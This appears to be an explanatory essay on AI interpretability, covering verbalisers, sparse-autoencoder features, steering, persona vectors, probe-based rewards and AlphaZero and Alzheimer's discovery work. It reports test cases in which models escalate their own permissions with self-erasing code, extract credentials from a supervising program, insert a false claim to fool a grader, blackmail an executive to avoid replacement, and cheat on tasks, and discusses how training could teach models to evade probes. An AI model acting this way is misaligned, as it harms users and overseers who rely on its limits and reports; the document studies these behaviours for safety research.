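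Internal evidence was more useful where the text allowed an innocent reading. Another early version of the model found a way to give itself permissions it wasn't supposed to have, using code that erased itself afterwards. The model wrote in a code comment that the erasure would keep later file comparisons tidy, which is plausible. But features for concealment and manipulation were active as it wrote the code, and the verbaliser's output described the erasure as a "cleanup to avoid detection". Both tools read the same activations, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent sources. The verbaliser is also a language model, and may tend to produce the most dramatic explanation that fits. Still, a developer who had read only the comment would have been more likely to accept the code.

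Looking inside a model can also help rule out deception. Automated tests had shown that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes ignored the results of its tools. In one test, researchers rigged a calculator to return 492 for a sum whose answer was 491, and the model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. This could have been deception, since the model had been told to report results accurately. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the verbaliser's descriptions mentioned deception only when the model made the false report, not before. The descriptions suggested that the model had already worked out 491 and fell back on that answer. The researchers then traced the computation with SAE features and found that a feature for numbers ending in 91 outweighed one for numbers ending in 92. A developer would want to correct this fault, but it is much less alarming than a plan to mislead the user.

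### What an active feature means

Inferring a model's motives from a feature's label is risky. In one programming session, a user asked Mythos Preview to submit signed code, but the model didn't have the necessary credentials. It searched the computer for them and finally tried to extract them from the memory of the program supervising it. A feature labelled "unsafe and risky code" was active at times and peaked near the end.

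Anthropic's steering experiments gave some support both to the theory that this feature works as a warning and to the theory that it drives the behaviour. When the researchers suppressed the feature, the model didn't consider searching the memory and did the task by ordinary means. When they strengthened it, the model also searched less, but because it stopped and refused on safety grounds. In some other settings, a moderate increase made bad behaviour more common and a large one made it rarer. The researchers suggest that the feature represents both the risky idea and disapproval of it. A monitor can therefore use the feature to decide which sessions deserve a closer look, but not to tell whether the model is about to misbehave or to stop itself.

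A model may also represent an action as risky and still take it. In this session, the tools suggested that the model knew it might be crossing a line, but neither gave clear evidence that it knew it was doing something wrong. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Mythos 5, a later model, showed internal signs of treating reckless actions as transgressions even while it took them.

Anthropic had less success in explaining where these habits came from. It compared Mythos Preview before and after the later stages of training and found that cheating on tasks and doing more than the user asked had increased. But the effects of individual features often changed during training, and the researchers couldn't trace the new behaviour to particular ones. After this internal analysis stalled, they found the cause in some cases by searching the training data for telling phrases or commands. A similarly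 simple method might also have explained the language-switching in Opus 4.6.

### How a verbaliser can pass its test and still invent things

Much of this evidence depends on verbalisers, so it matters how far people can trust them. A description unrelated to the activation would do badly, because the second model, the reconstructor, couldn't rebuild the activation from it.

The verbaliser might still use a private code, in which odd word choices carry information that only the reconstructor can decode. The researchers tested for this by rewording the descriptions, shuffling their parts and translating them into French. The reconstruction score fell only slightly each time, so most of the useful information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

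But the score applies to the whole description, which can include a false claim among several true ones. In one example, the verbaliser wrongly described a text about Korean historical records as mentioning a particular chronicle. The wrong title still helps the reconstructor a little, because it indicates the right country and subject. When the researchers deleted single claims, they found that true claims mattered more to the reconstruction than false ones, and that false claims on the right subject mattered more than unrelated ones. These differences were too noisy to show whether any particular claim was true. The share of false claims stayed about the same throughout training, even as the reconstruction improved.

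They therefore recommend trusting general themes more than details, and giving more weight to a claim that recurs at several tokens. Both rules work for statements about the text, which anyone can check by reading it. Nobody knows whether they also work for statements about the model's thinking, because there is no record of that thinking to compare the statements with. Recurrence could mislead here, because if a verbaliser tends to report a safety test in any conversation about weapons, it will do so at every token.

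### The Jacobian lens

In July 2026, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the Jacobian lens, a tool that doesn't need a second language model to write descriptions. As Bownds explains in *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026), the lens finds the concepts a model is ready to put into words, whether or not it does. It measures how an activation affects what the model eventually writes, averaged over many contexts.

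A Jacobian is a table of how much each output of a calculation changes when someone slightly changes each input. Suppose that in a model with two neurons, raising the first by 1 raises the score of the word "test" by 2 on average, and raising the second by 1 lowers it by 1. For an activation of (0.5, 0.2), the combined effect on "test" is

2 × 0.5 − 1 × 0.2 = 0.8

so the model leans towards the word even if it is about to write a different one.

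The paper takes its name from global workspace theory, which holds that the brain makes a small set of representations available for speech and deliberate reasoning while most processing stays automatic. Gurnee and colleagues argue that language models have something similar. In Anthropic's example, once the concept "France" is in the workspace, Claude can use it to recall the country's capital, currency or continent. When the researchers blocked the workspace, Claude could still hold an ordinary conversation but lost its more advanced abilities. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example of the lens on an open model, and cautions that none of this shows whether Claude has experiences.

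Claude Sonnet 4.5 never blackmailed anyone in a test that gave it the opportunity, but it did so 7% of the time when researchers suppressed concepts related to testing inside the model. This is the important result for an auditor because it comes closer than anything in the system cards to a fault that testing missed and an internal method found.

The rise might have another cause. If blocking the whole workspace removes a model's more advanced abilities, suppressing part of it could impair the judgement that keeps the model from blackmail. Researchers could test this by suppressing unrelated concepts equally strongly, much as Anthropic did with its sentences about trains, and seeing whether the blackmail rate stays at zero. Because the setting is artificial, 7% isn't an estimate of how often the model would blackmail anyone in real use. The result also came about ten months after Sonnet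 4.5 went on sale, too late to affect the decision to release it.

### Instead of reading the model's reasoning

Developers now rely heavily on reading the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. OpenAI says this method became less dependable with GPT-6 Astra. If the trend continues, developers might have to do some of this checking with tools that look inside the model.

Interpretability tools can already detect some things that models leave out of what they write. In one training task, Mythos Preview had instructions not to use macros (small scripts that automate a program). It used them anyway, and added a line to its code saying that it hadn't. Nothing the model wrote explained why it added the false line, but the verbaliser described it as a trick to get past an automated grader. Anthropic didn't test whether thoughts about a grader caused the behaviour, and a careful reader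 would have been suspicious of the line anyway.

The verbaliser's descriptions also miss things that are explicit in the model's written output. In the blackmail test on Opus 4.6, the output included suspicions of being tested more often than the verbaliser detected them, partly because Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sampled only 50 tokens from a response of several thousand. But even descriptions of tokens right next to a written suspicion didn't mention it. Anyone who relied on the verbaliser instead of reading the reasoning would have learned less about the model.

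Another obstacle is the amount of compute verbalisers need. A verbaliser writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so describing every token of a 10,000-token transcript would produce 5 million tokens of text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to cover longer transcripts in full, and real audits often involve such transcripts. Auditors can apply probes and SAE features to every token, but each covers only certain concepts.

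Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that a verbaliser's descriptions might be harder for a model to distort than its written reasoning, because training rewards the verbaliser for describing the activation as fully as possible, including anything the model would otherwise withhold. They also worry about information that a model can't put into words. If a hidden trigger for bad behaviour were like this, a probe could find it while a verbaliser missed it.

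The case for a replacement would be strongest if developers moved to models that reason in lists of numbers instead of words, as Nanda's team expects. But verbalisers first learn from summaries of text, so a model that did most of its thinking without text would give them much less to start from. Researchers would also have fewer ways to check whether a verbaliser's description was true.

It would also help if people outside Anthropic could check these methods on the models that matter most. Outside groups, including government organisations, tested Mythos Preview, but Anthropic itself did the analysis of the model's internals in the card. A copy of the model wrote the descriptions of its activations, and Claude-based systems sorted the training transcripts. Models from one family may share blind spots, and faults that fall in them would go unreported. While developers can still read a model's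 reasoning, it makes sense to read that first and use the verbaliser on passages where the reasoning doesn't explain what the model did.

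## Can knowledge of internal features be used to correct a model?

A developer who finds a fault usually corrects it by rewriting the model's instructions or training it further, and neither requires knowing which features are responsible. Other methods do use a model's internals to improve it, and Zhang and colleagues list more than 200 papers on them. Researchers can change a model's activations while it runs, use features to trace and undo the harm from bad training data, or use them to control what a model learns. Each approach has worked in experiments, but ordinary methods have sometimes fixed the same fault more simply.

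### Desperation and calm

The Golden Gate feature changed what Claude wrote about, but developers care more about changing how a model behaves. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) describes an attempt to do this with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Researchers listed 171 emotion words, had the model write short stories about characters who felt each emotion, and recorded its activations as it processed the stories. They used the activation pattern characteristic of each emotion as that emotion's vector, or direction.

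The vectors seem to respond to more than emotional language. In one check, a user reports taking Tylenol and asks for advice, and only the dose varies between prompts. As the dose rises to a life-threatening amount, the "afraid" vector becomes more active and the "calm" vector less active.

In the blackmail test that Astral Codex Ten recounted, the model works as an email assistant at an invented company. It learns from the emails that another AI is about to replace it, and that the executive responsible is having an affair. An early version of Sonnet 4.5 chose blackmail 22% of the time. Adding the "desperate" vector raised that rate, and adding the "calm" vector lowered it. The two vectors had the same effects on cheating in programming tasks that the model couldn't complete honestly.

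This is good evidence that the vectors influence the model's behaviour, but they are awkward to use for controlling it. Adding a moderate amount of the "anger" vector made blackmail more common, while a large amount led the model to reveal the affair to the whole company, which destroyed its leverage. Weakening the "nervous" vector also increased blackmail. Removing unpleasant emotions therefore does not necessarily make a model safer, and a developer would have to test each vector at several strengths.

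When researchers strengthened the "desperate" vector, the model sometimes cheated while its written reasoning looked composed and methodical. Someone reading only that reasoning would have seen no sign of the vector's influence. Anthropic suggests monitoring such vectors for sudden rises as a warning of bad behaviour, which may be more useful than steering with them.

The released version of Sonnet 4.5 rarely blackmails anyone in this test, presumably because further training, the ordinary method, had already mostly fixed the fault. The announcement also doesn't compare the "calm" vector with a plain instruction, such as never to threaten anyone, and prompting easily beat steering in AxBench. In the system cards discussed earlier, Anthropic used steering to test its models, not to correct the versions it released.

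### What steering costs

Steering usually makes the same change at every token. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) suggests suppressing a vector in this way to correct unwanted traits a model picked up in training, without retraining it.

But the change can also disturb other features. Suppose "calm" is the direction (0.6, 0.8) and a feature for deadlines is the direction (1, 0). Adding half of the calm vector changes the activation by (0.3, 0.4), so the deadline reading rises by 0.3 even though no deadline has changed. Real models have many more dimensions in which to separate features, but superposition would still make some overlap unavoidable.

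The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that Anthropic made models less intelligent when it suppressed bad traits in this way. Researchers could suppress evaluation awareness in Mythos Preview only slightly before the output degenerated. Such side effects are tolerable in a test, but a company would be reluctant to sell a model made slightly worse at everything to prevent a rare fault.

One way to reduce the side effects is to intervene only when necessary. Anthropic recorded the activations of three open models as they played 275 characters, including an editor, a jester and a ghost, and used them to find an "Assistant Axis", which measures how close a model is to its ordinary assistant character. Activation capping limits how far the activations can move along this axis instead of adding a fixed amount each time, so it should leave most ordinary conversations unchanged. People can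 try a capped model in a public research demo.

### The toxic persona

A developer who trains a model on bad examples of one task can make it misbehave on others. Models that learn to write insecure code, for instance, may start giving malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, produced the same effect at OpenAI by training GPT-4o on wrong advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. When a user asked the version trained on bad car advice for ways to make money quickly, its suggestions included robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme.

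The researchers then looked for the cause:

1. They gave the original and damaged models the same 44 questions, and used an SAE with 2.1 million features to see which features had become more active.
2. They took the 1,000 features that had risen most and added each one to the original model.
3. They kept the ten that caused the most misbehaviour while leaving no more than 10% of the answers incoherent.
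4. They suppressed these ten in the damaged models, which reduced the misbehaviour, and read the texts that activated each feature most.

The most influential feature responded to the speech of morally dubious characters, and to jailbreaks that ask a chatbot to play a role. Wang and colleagues call it the "toxic persona" feature. Many of the other nine features related to sarcasm. Their explanation is that GPT-4o had learned to imitate many kinds of character from its original training text. In their view, strengthening the villains is an easy way to make bad car advice more likely, but it also makes the model more likely to give bad advice on other subjects.

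Later work supports this account. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models. Steering with a single feature made normal models misbehave up to 62% of the time, and brought damaged models almost back to normal. When they searched a million web documents for the source of these features, they repeatedly found stories about villains and domination. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identified the relevant directions before the model was damaged and compared them with random ones, which makes it less likely that the directions are a by-product of the damage.

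*Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, OpenAI's follow-up from December 2025, examined features that had become less active after the bad training. One of them seemed to represent ChatGPT's usual helpful tone. Strengthening it brought both misaligned and incoherent answers below 1% in every damaged model, whereas the other features that restored good behaviour also made answers less coherent. So steering doesn't always do obvious harm, though writing coherently is a much easier test than solving hard maths or programming problems.

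However, the most practical repair in the original paper was further training, which made no use of internal features. Wang and colleagues took the model damaged by insecure code and trained it on about 120 examples of secure code. This left a misalignment score of 0.1%, which came from a single ambiguous answer. Similar training on correct health advice, which is unrelated to code, left 0.5%. Most developers would surely prefer this to steering, because they could then run the model normally. The persona account still helps explain why so little training was enough, since weakening one character should take less work than correcting hundreds of separate habits.

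Researchers could also have reached that explanation without looking inside the model. OpenAI produced the same kind of damage in o3-mini, a model that writes out its reasoning, and the damaged versions sometimes wrote that they were adopting a "bad boy" persona. Someone reading that reasoning could have guessed that characters were involved. Wang and colleagues say they made progress faster with SAEs than with simpler ways of finding directions. Their report is useful because they tried both, but it isn't a controlled comparison.

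The features may be more valuable as an early warning. When the researchers mixed good and bad training examples, the toxic persona feature became noticeably more active with only 5% bad data, while the model still scored 0% for misalignment. Misbehaviour appeared somewhere between 25% and 75% bad data. A developer could use the feature to catch contaminated data before it did visible harm. But if 5% bad data is harmless, the feature could also raise many false alarms.

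A more convincing case is a model that OpenAI trained to cheat on programming tasks. It too scored 0% on the main test, and its toxic persona feature was also more active than before. Other tests showed that it had become more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, so the warning was correct in this case.

Wang and colleagues point out that their task was fairly easy. They already knew what the fault was, could reproduce it at will, and had the model from just before a short period of training. They had also damaged these copies of GPT-4o on purpose, so the experiments don't show how well the method would work on a fault a company discovered in its own product after months of varied training.

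### Screening data and preventing drift

In August 2025, Anthropic announced persona vectors, a method that needs neither an SAE nor a damaged model. A researcher describes a trait, such as evil, flattery or a tendency to invent facts, and an automated process produces examples of the model with and without it. The vector is the difference between the average activations:

$$v = \bar{x}_{\text{with trait}} - \bar{x}_{\text{without trait}}$$

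Anthropic tested applications of these vectors on two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

A developer can use the vectors to check data before training a model on it. If an example strongly activates the "evil" vector, training on it may push the model toward that trait. According to The Decoder, the method flagged examples in LMSYS-Chat-1M, a large collection of real conversations, that a language model acting as a judge had missed. This is encouraging because asking a language model to read the data is the simple baseline the method has to beat. A developer would still want to know how much removing the flagged examples improves the model, and how many useful examples the filter also removes.

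The vectors can also help when the training data contains both good and bad lessons. VentureBeat describes "preventative steering", in which researchers add the unwanted vector during training. Suppose that imitating the bad examples requires the activations to move 3 units in the "evil" direction. Normally the weights would change to produce those 3 units. If researchers add those units themselves, training puts much less pressure on the weights to change. After training, the researchers stop adding the vector, and most of the evil behavior disappears.

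Anthropic compares preventative steering to a vaccine, though it may be closer to a motor on a bicycle, since the rider's legs don't get stronger while the motor does the work. VentureBeat reports that it preserved the models' general abilities better than suppressing the trait afterwards, which would make it one of the more promising uses of a feature. Its main limitation is that somebody has to name the trait before training. If the bad examples are easy to identify and teach nothing useful, it is simpler to delete them.

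### Choosing what a model learns

Goodfire wants to extend this kind of control to everything a model learns. It set out this idea, which it calls intentional design, in *Intentionally designing the future of AI* (February 2026). Developers currently choose the training data and then test the finished model to find out what it learned. Goodfire would instead look at what the model is about to learn from each example and let developers choose what to accept.

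Its illustration is a text that solves mathematical problems in the speech of a pirate. A model that trains on many such texts gets better at mathematics but also starts talking like a pirate all the time. To separate the two lessons, Goodfire gives every SAE feature a score:

$$s_i = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} f_{i,t}\,(d_i \cdot g_t)$$

T is the number of tokens in the text, f is how active feature i is at token t, and d is the feature's direction. The gradient, g, shows how changes in the activation at that token would affect the model's error. If a feature is active and its direction lines up with the gradient, the text is likely to have a large effect on that feature. A person or another language model can then read the features' labels and decide to keep the mathematics features and remove the pirate ones.

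Removing the pirate directions from each update doesn't eliminate pirate speech, because it still helps the model predict the text and the model learns another way to produce it. Goodfire therefore tries to work with the training process instead of blocking it, and lists preventative steering among its inspirations.

Goodfire admits that a developer could fix the pirate problem by other means, such as writing the same solutions in ordinary English. It hopes that using features would save developers from doing this separately for every unwanted lesson. But that approach depends heavily on the features' labels. In the experiments by Kantamneni and colleagues, a feature labelled for living rooms didn't respond to the French for "living room". A developer who used such a label to reject a lesson might remove it only in English. Goodfire says its current techniques can shape only relatively simple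 behaviours, and presents the rest as a long-term goal.

### Rewarding better corrections

Its most concrete result concerns hallucinations, which are false claims that a model presents as fact. Checking them is expensive because a long answer may contain dozens of claims, each of which needs a web search. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, used probes as a substitute for most of this checking when they trained Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google:

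1. Gemini 2.5 Pro, with access to web search, labelled claims in Gemma's answers as supported or false. The researchers used these labels to train probes that find claims in the text and estimate whether each is false.
2. When the probes flagged a claim, Gemma had to keep it, withdraw it or correct it.
3. Two more probes, which had learned from Gemini's grades, estimated whether a withdrawal or correction was good. The researchers combined this estimate with ratings for being readable and on topic.
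4. Reinforcement learning, a form of training that makes highly rewarded outputs more likely, then adjusted Gemma's weights.

The complete system reduced hallucinations by 58%, but retraining the model accounts for only a small part of this. Of every 100 false claims that the original model would have made, the retrained model avoided 10 by itself, without the probes. The researchers also inserted corrections into the answer as Gemma wrote it, which prevented another 35 by making the rest of the answer more accurate. The corrections themselves resolved 13 more.

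The 58% reduction also requires the model to write 32 versions of each correction so that the probes can pick the best. Adding the monitoring probes and inserted corrections to the original Gemma, without reinforcement learning, achieved a reduction of roughly 31%, so the experiment is at least as much a success for monitoring as for training. The probes still caught only 56% of the retrained model's false claims, and the model mishandled 42% of those.

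The side effects were small. Gemma's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 69.2 to 67.2, while most other scores barely changed. The retrained model made about 63 checkable claims per answer, like the original, so it didn't become more accurate by saying less. With corrections inserted, the number fell to 59.

When the researchers chose among 256 possible corrections, their success rate was nearly 15 percentage points higher with the probes than with the simple alternative of asking Gemma to grade the corrections itself. Gemma's activations evidently contained information about the quality of a correction that was missing from its written grades.

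The comparison with ordinary reinforcement learning is mostly about cost. Computing the rewards for the first 300 steps of training cost about $3,818, and Prasad and colleagues estimate that using Gemini to compute them would have cost about $344,064, or 90 times as much. They would have to train another copy of Gemma on Gemini's grades to find out how much accuracy, if any, they lose by using the cheaper rewards. It would also help to know how much Gemma would improve if they simply fine-tuned it on answers that Gemini had checked.

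### When the score improves but the fault remains

Many researchers worry about any method that trains a model on a signal from its own internals, because training can improve the signal without fixing the fault. Suppose a probe for false claims reads only the first of two neurons. A false claim produces the activation (0.9, 0.1), so the probe scores it 0.9. If developers train the model to lower that score, the weights may shift so that the same claim produces (0.1, 0.9), while later layers learn to read the second neuron instead. The score falls to 0.1, but the model still makes the claim. The developers are worse off than before because the probe no longer detects the fault.

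Goodfire agrees that simple versions of this training fail this way. It therefore runs the reward probe on a frozen copy of the original model. The copy reads the new model's text, so rearranging the new model's activations alone can't change the score. Training could still produce wording that the probe scores too highly, as it can with any automatic grader. The Claude model that put chocolate in its recipes in Anthropic's auditing exercise imitated this kind of exploitation.

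The evidence so far supports Goodfire. The retrained Gemma made fewer false claims, according to Gemini, which checked them against the web. The reward probes also chose corrections as well with the retrained model's activations as with the frozen copy's, so training hadn't hidden the information from them. Gemini had supplied the probes' labels, so the two could share some mistakes, although the researchers also checked results by hand. Prasad and colleagues accept that longer training might defeat the safeguard.

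This result is much harder to extend to deception, because nobody can look up whether a model intends to deceive. People can check claims about history, which is how we know the training improved more than the probe's score. If a probe for deception stopped detecting it after training, the developer might have no independent way to tell whether the model had become honest or had learned to evade the probe. Anthropic similarly warns that training a model not to express emotions could leave the underlying patterns in place and teach the model to mask them.

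Goodfire suggests using one set of interpretability tools for training and another for testing. SAEs need little enough computing power to run throughout training, and developers could save verbalisers and AI agents for a thorough examination before release. This is sensible, but these tools all read the same activations, and Goodfire concedes that their shared assumptions limit their independence. A developer who keeps retraining until the model passes the final examination is also selecting for models that pass it, which is the leak Amodei warned about. Goodfire calls all such solutions hypothetical and says they would need extensive testing before anyone used them to train a leading model.

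People can avoid some of these risks by using the internal evidence to decide what to fix, then fixing it by ordinary means. Anthropic did this with the suspicious transcripts from Mythos Preview's training and with the language-switching in Claude Opus 4.6. In both cases the tools influenced a model that Anthropic later offered to customers, but Anthropic didn't train the model to satisfy the tools.

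## Can people learn new science from trained networks?

Interpretability might help people learn from models as well as correct them. If a network makes better predictions than the experts, it may have learned something they don't know, and researchers could look for it in the activations and teach it to people. Amodei hopes biologists will do this with models trained on DNA and proteins. But Schut, Tomašev and colleagues point out in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025) that a machine's advantage can also come from raw computing power, in which case there may be little to learn from it.

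### Finding what people already know

Much of what researchers find in such networks is familiar. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without human games. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022), Tom McGrath and colleagues could still decode many human chess concepts from its activations.

The same is true of Evo 2, the DNA model that contains a recognisable tree of life. Its developers worked with Goodfire to train an SAE on its activations, and found features for the points where cells splice genes, for elements of protein structure, and for viral DNA that has become part of a bacterium's genome. Biologists already knew about all of these, although the model had learned them without labels.

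Rediscoveries like these are a useful test of the tools, because biologists can check a feature's label against existing maps of the genome. If a feature matches nothing on those maps, it could be unknown biology, an oddity of the training data or an artifact of the SAE, and researchers would need further experiments to tell which.

### Searching for unfamiliar chess ideas

Schut and colleagues, who included McGrath, wanted to find chess concepts that people didn't already have. They looked for them in four steps:

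1. They took two versions of AlphaZero, one 75 rating points stronger than the other, and kept the positions in which the two preferred different moves. The ideas that matter in these positions are probably ones the program learned late in its training.
2. AlphaZero searches through many possible continuations before it moves. For each position, the researchers looked for a direction in the activations that separated the continuation it chose from ones it rejected. They call this direction a concept vector.
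3. They tested whether another network could learn the concept.
4. They tested whether the concept was more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human ones.

In the second step, let z⁺ be the activation at move t of the chosen continuation and z⁻ the activation at the same point in a rejected one. The concept vector v is the solution to

$$\min \lVert v \rVert_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v \cdot z_t^{+} \ge v \cdot z_t^{-} \ \text{ for every } t$$

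leaving aside the trivial answer in which v is all zeros. Minimising the sum of the absolute values in v keeps most of them at zero, much as the penalty in an SAE does. Suppose the chosen continuation produces the activations (0.6, 0.2) and then (0.8, 0.1), while the rejected one produces (0.5, 0.7) and then (0.3, 0.9). The direction (1, 0) gives the chosen continuation the higher score both times, 0.6 against 0.5 and 0.8 against 0.3. Nobody has to say beforehand what the direction means.

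One of the layers they used has 16,384 neurons, so it is easy to find a direction that fits a single position by accident. The last two steps remove these accidental matches. In the third step, the researchers collected other positions that fitted the same concept vector. They chose an early version of AlphaZero that picked the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of these positions. They trained it on some of the positions and tested it on the rest. It improved much more than a copy trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This step eliminated 97.6% of the candidate concepts.

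In the last step, they recorded activations for 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and as many from human games. They kept a concept only if they could reconstruct its vector more accurately from the activations for AlphaZero's games than from those for human games. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, so about 17 out of 1,000 candidates would survive both tests.

A concept that passes may still have familiar parts. In one position, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a sensible square. AlphaZero first moved it further forward, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreated it to the grandmaster's square. Strong players know this trick. The follow-up was less familiar. White sacrificed the queen a few moves later, which was possible because the pawn's advance had weakened Black's king. The grandmaster called the bishop move "clever".

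### Four grandmasters

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn the concepts. Each attempted puzzles based on three or four of them, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and attempted new puzzles based on the same concepts. Together they solved 13 of 52 puzzles (25%) before studying the solutions and 24 of 51 (47%) afterwards. All four improved, one from 0 to 5 out of 12 and another only from 6 out of 16 to 7 out of 15. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

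Schut and colleagues call this a proof of concept, which is fair because only four people took part. They also acknowledge that the solutions may have just encouraged the players to look for strange moves, although players this strong do that anyway.

When the researchers taught the early version of AlphaZero, they compared it with a copy that had studied random positions, but they had no such control group for the grandmasters. Players often learn from chess programs by studying their games, so the grandmasters might have improved just as much by going through AlphaZero's solutions to random positions. In that case, the concept vectors would have contributed nothing to their improvement. Somebody could still run this comparison with other strong players because the puzzles are public, but it is hard for outsiders to repeat the search for concepts because AlphaZero is not.

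The players may also have learned more than their scores show, since only AlphaZero's move counted as correct. The 2023 preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, reports that after the training the grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments but chose a different one.

The researchers never told the grandmasters what the concepts were and struggled to put them into words themselves. If the grandmasters learned something, it was a feel for certain positions rather than a principle they could write down.

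### A signal in the blood

Goodfire's work on Alzheimer's disease did produce a result that people can put into words. Prima Mente, a neuroscience company, trained a model called Pleiades on human DNA and on methylation, the chemical tags that help control which genes are active. When cells die, fragments of their DNA enter the blood, and GEN, a biotechnology news site, reports that Pleiades can identify the type of cell a fragment came from. Prima Mente then trained a classifier on the model's activations to detect Alzheimer's from blood samples, using data from 81 people, about half of whom had the disease.

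The classifier worked well, but it might have been using any of a huge number of signals. According to Goodfire, Prima Mente had to narrow these down before it could test particular ones in experiments and move towards regulatory approval.

Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* describes how the two companies did this. Using linear probes, the researchers found that the activations accurately encoded both methylation and fragment length, but this didn't show which of the two the classifier used. So they trained an SAE and estimated how much each feature contributed to the diagnosis. Nine features accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine closely tracked fragment length. The researchers had expected methylation to matter most.

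The length of DNA fragments could plausibly carry information. DNA in a cell wraps around small clusters of proteins, which protect it when the cell dies, so many fragments are about 167 base pairs long, the length associated with one cluster. An unusual number of shorter fragments could be a sign that something has disturbed this packaging.

Cancer researchers already use fragment lengths to look for tumours, but Goodfire claims that nobody had systematically tried this for Alzheimer's. The signal is therefore a known kind found in a new disease, which is still worth finding. Goodfire's *Life Sciences* goes further, calling it the "first major finding in the natural sciences" to come from reverse-engineering a foundation model, a large model that people can adapt to many tasks.

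To test the idea without Pleiades, the researchers built a simple statistical classifier from 11 measures of fragment length, selected from 2,478. They built similar classifiers from the signals that earlier studies had used, and tried all the classifiers on 25 people from a separate study. The scores are AUROCs, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Signal | Score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
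| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56 to 0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29 to 0.79 |
| Type of cell the DNA came from | 0.54 | 0.31 to 0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66 to 0.97 |

So independent data gave the finding only weak support. The interval for fragment length barely excludes guessing, and it overlaps too much with the interval for methylation to be confident that length is the better signal. The combined classifier scored 0.51 on people with Parkinson's disease. Goodfire takes this as a hint that the signal is specific to Alzheimer's, though a classifier can fail on new data for more ordinary reasons.

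Goodfire also warns that length might reflect differences in sample collection rather than the disease. For instance, if patients' blood sat in the laboratory longer than other people's, the DNA might have broken down differently. A second group of patients makes this explanation less likely, but the company still needs larger studies, which it says are under way.

Biologists might also have found the signal without interpretability. The final classifier uses ordinary statistics, and the cancer research had already given biologists a reason to try fragment length. Goodfire claims only that the SAE helped researchers choose which hypothesis to test first. This could be very valuable when there are thousands of candidates and each experiment takes months, but we don't know how long biologists would have taken to find the signal without it.

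### Designs that physicists can't explain

Mario Krenn, who studies the use of AI in physics at the University of Tübingen, worries that people may not be able to understand what machines discover. His programs design physics experiments, and his team usually needs weeks to work out why a new design works. *Philosophy of Autonomous Science* (Krenn and Champion, 2026) describes one program that produced more than a dozen designs for gravitational-wave detectors that would, in theory, be more sensitive than existing ones. The researchers could check this by calculation, but after half a year they still couldn't explain the underlying idea.

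Krenn calls a future full of such solutions the "dystopia of future science", according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026). He finds it unacceptable because he thinks the whole goal of physics is to understand things from first principles. An engineer might be content with a detector that works, but people who know why it works can use the idea elsewhere. This is close to what Krenn and Champion mean by understanding. They borrow their definition from the philosophers Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks, who hold that scientists understand a phenomenon when they have a theory whose consequences they can roughly predict without exact calculations.

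Krenn isn't fatalistic, and he has had some success making the solutions themselves easier to follow. His program Theseus represents quantum experiments as graphs and removes every unnecessary part. In one case his team saw at once why a solution worked and extended it to more complicated systems.

Krenn and Champion doubt that looking inside the machine is the best way to learn from it. They are probably right about the detectors, since physicists already have the complete designs but can't see the idea in them, and a map of the program that found the designs might not help. Krenn and Champion would rather build a "Teacher AI" that explains new ideas, answers questions and sets exercises, because people learn from each other by talking, not by examining neurons. Such a teacher could give an appealing but wrong explanation, as activation verbalisers sometimes do. A good test would be for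 physicists to use the explanation to design another detector and calculate whether it performs as expected.

### Teaching in steps

Been Kim, a Google DeepMind researcher who worked on the chess study, also sees this as a teaching problem, but she starts from the network's internals. She draws on the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's "zone of proximal development", which is what a learner can do with help but not yet alone. On this view, researchers have to present what they extract from a network in steps that people can follow. This is why she and her colleagues on the chess study discarded concepts that another network couldn't learn, used puzzles instead of explanations, and recruited some of the best players in the world, who were already closest to understanding the concepts.

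The filter may have removed the most unfamiliar ideas along with the useless ones. The approach may also be hard to use outside chess. Newsroom America notes that science has no obvious equivalent of chess puzzles, and that scientists would probably be dissatisfied with methods they couldn't fully explain to their colleagues. Grandmasters, by contrast, only have to find the right move. Kim thinks it is worth trying to learn from complex scientific networks, though she has no guarantee that people will learn anything.

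### Why these may be the easier cases

Orgad and colleagues rated the chess study highly for validation, which seems generous given that it had four players and no control group. It meets their standard in one important way, because the researchers taught people what they found and measured the effect on their chess. The Alzheimer's work also led to action, in the form of a new kind of blood test, but the evidence that it helps is weaker so far. If the larger studies confirm that the test works, it will be the better example, since it would matter to people with no interest in neural networks. The Evo 2 features don't meet the standard by themselves, because confirming known biology doesn't give anyone a reason to act differently.

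General language models will probably be harder to learn from in this way. AlphaZero has a single goal, and anyone can check its ideas by playing them out. The Alzheimer's classifier is used for one question, which doctors can answer by other means. Tests on new puzzles or new patients should therefore eventually expose a wrong explanation of either network, but a wrong explanation of a language model's motives might go unnoticed.

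A search for discoveries can also succeed while missing most of what a network has learned. Schut and colleagues discarded more than 98% of their candidates and still had enough left to teach. But an auditor who ignored 98% of a model's features might well miss a dangerous one.

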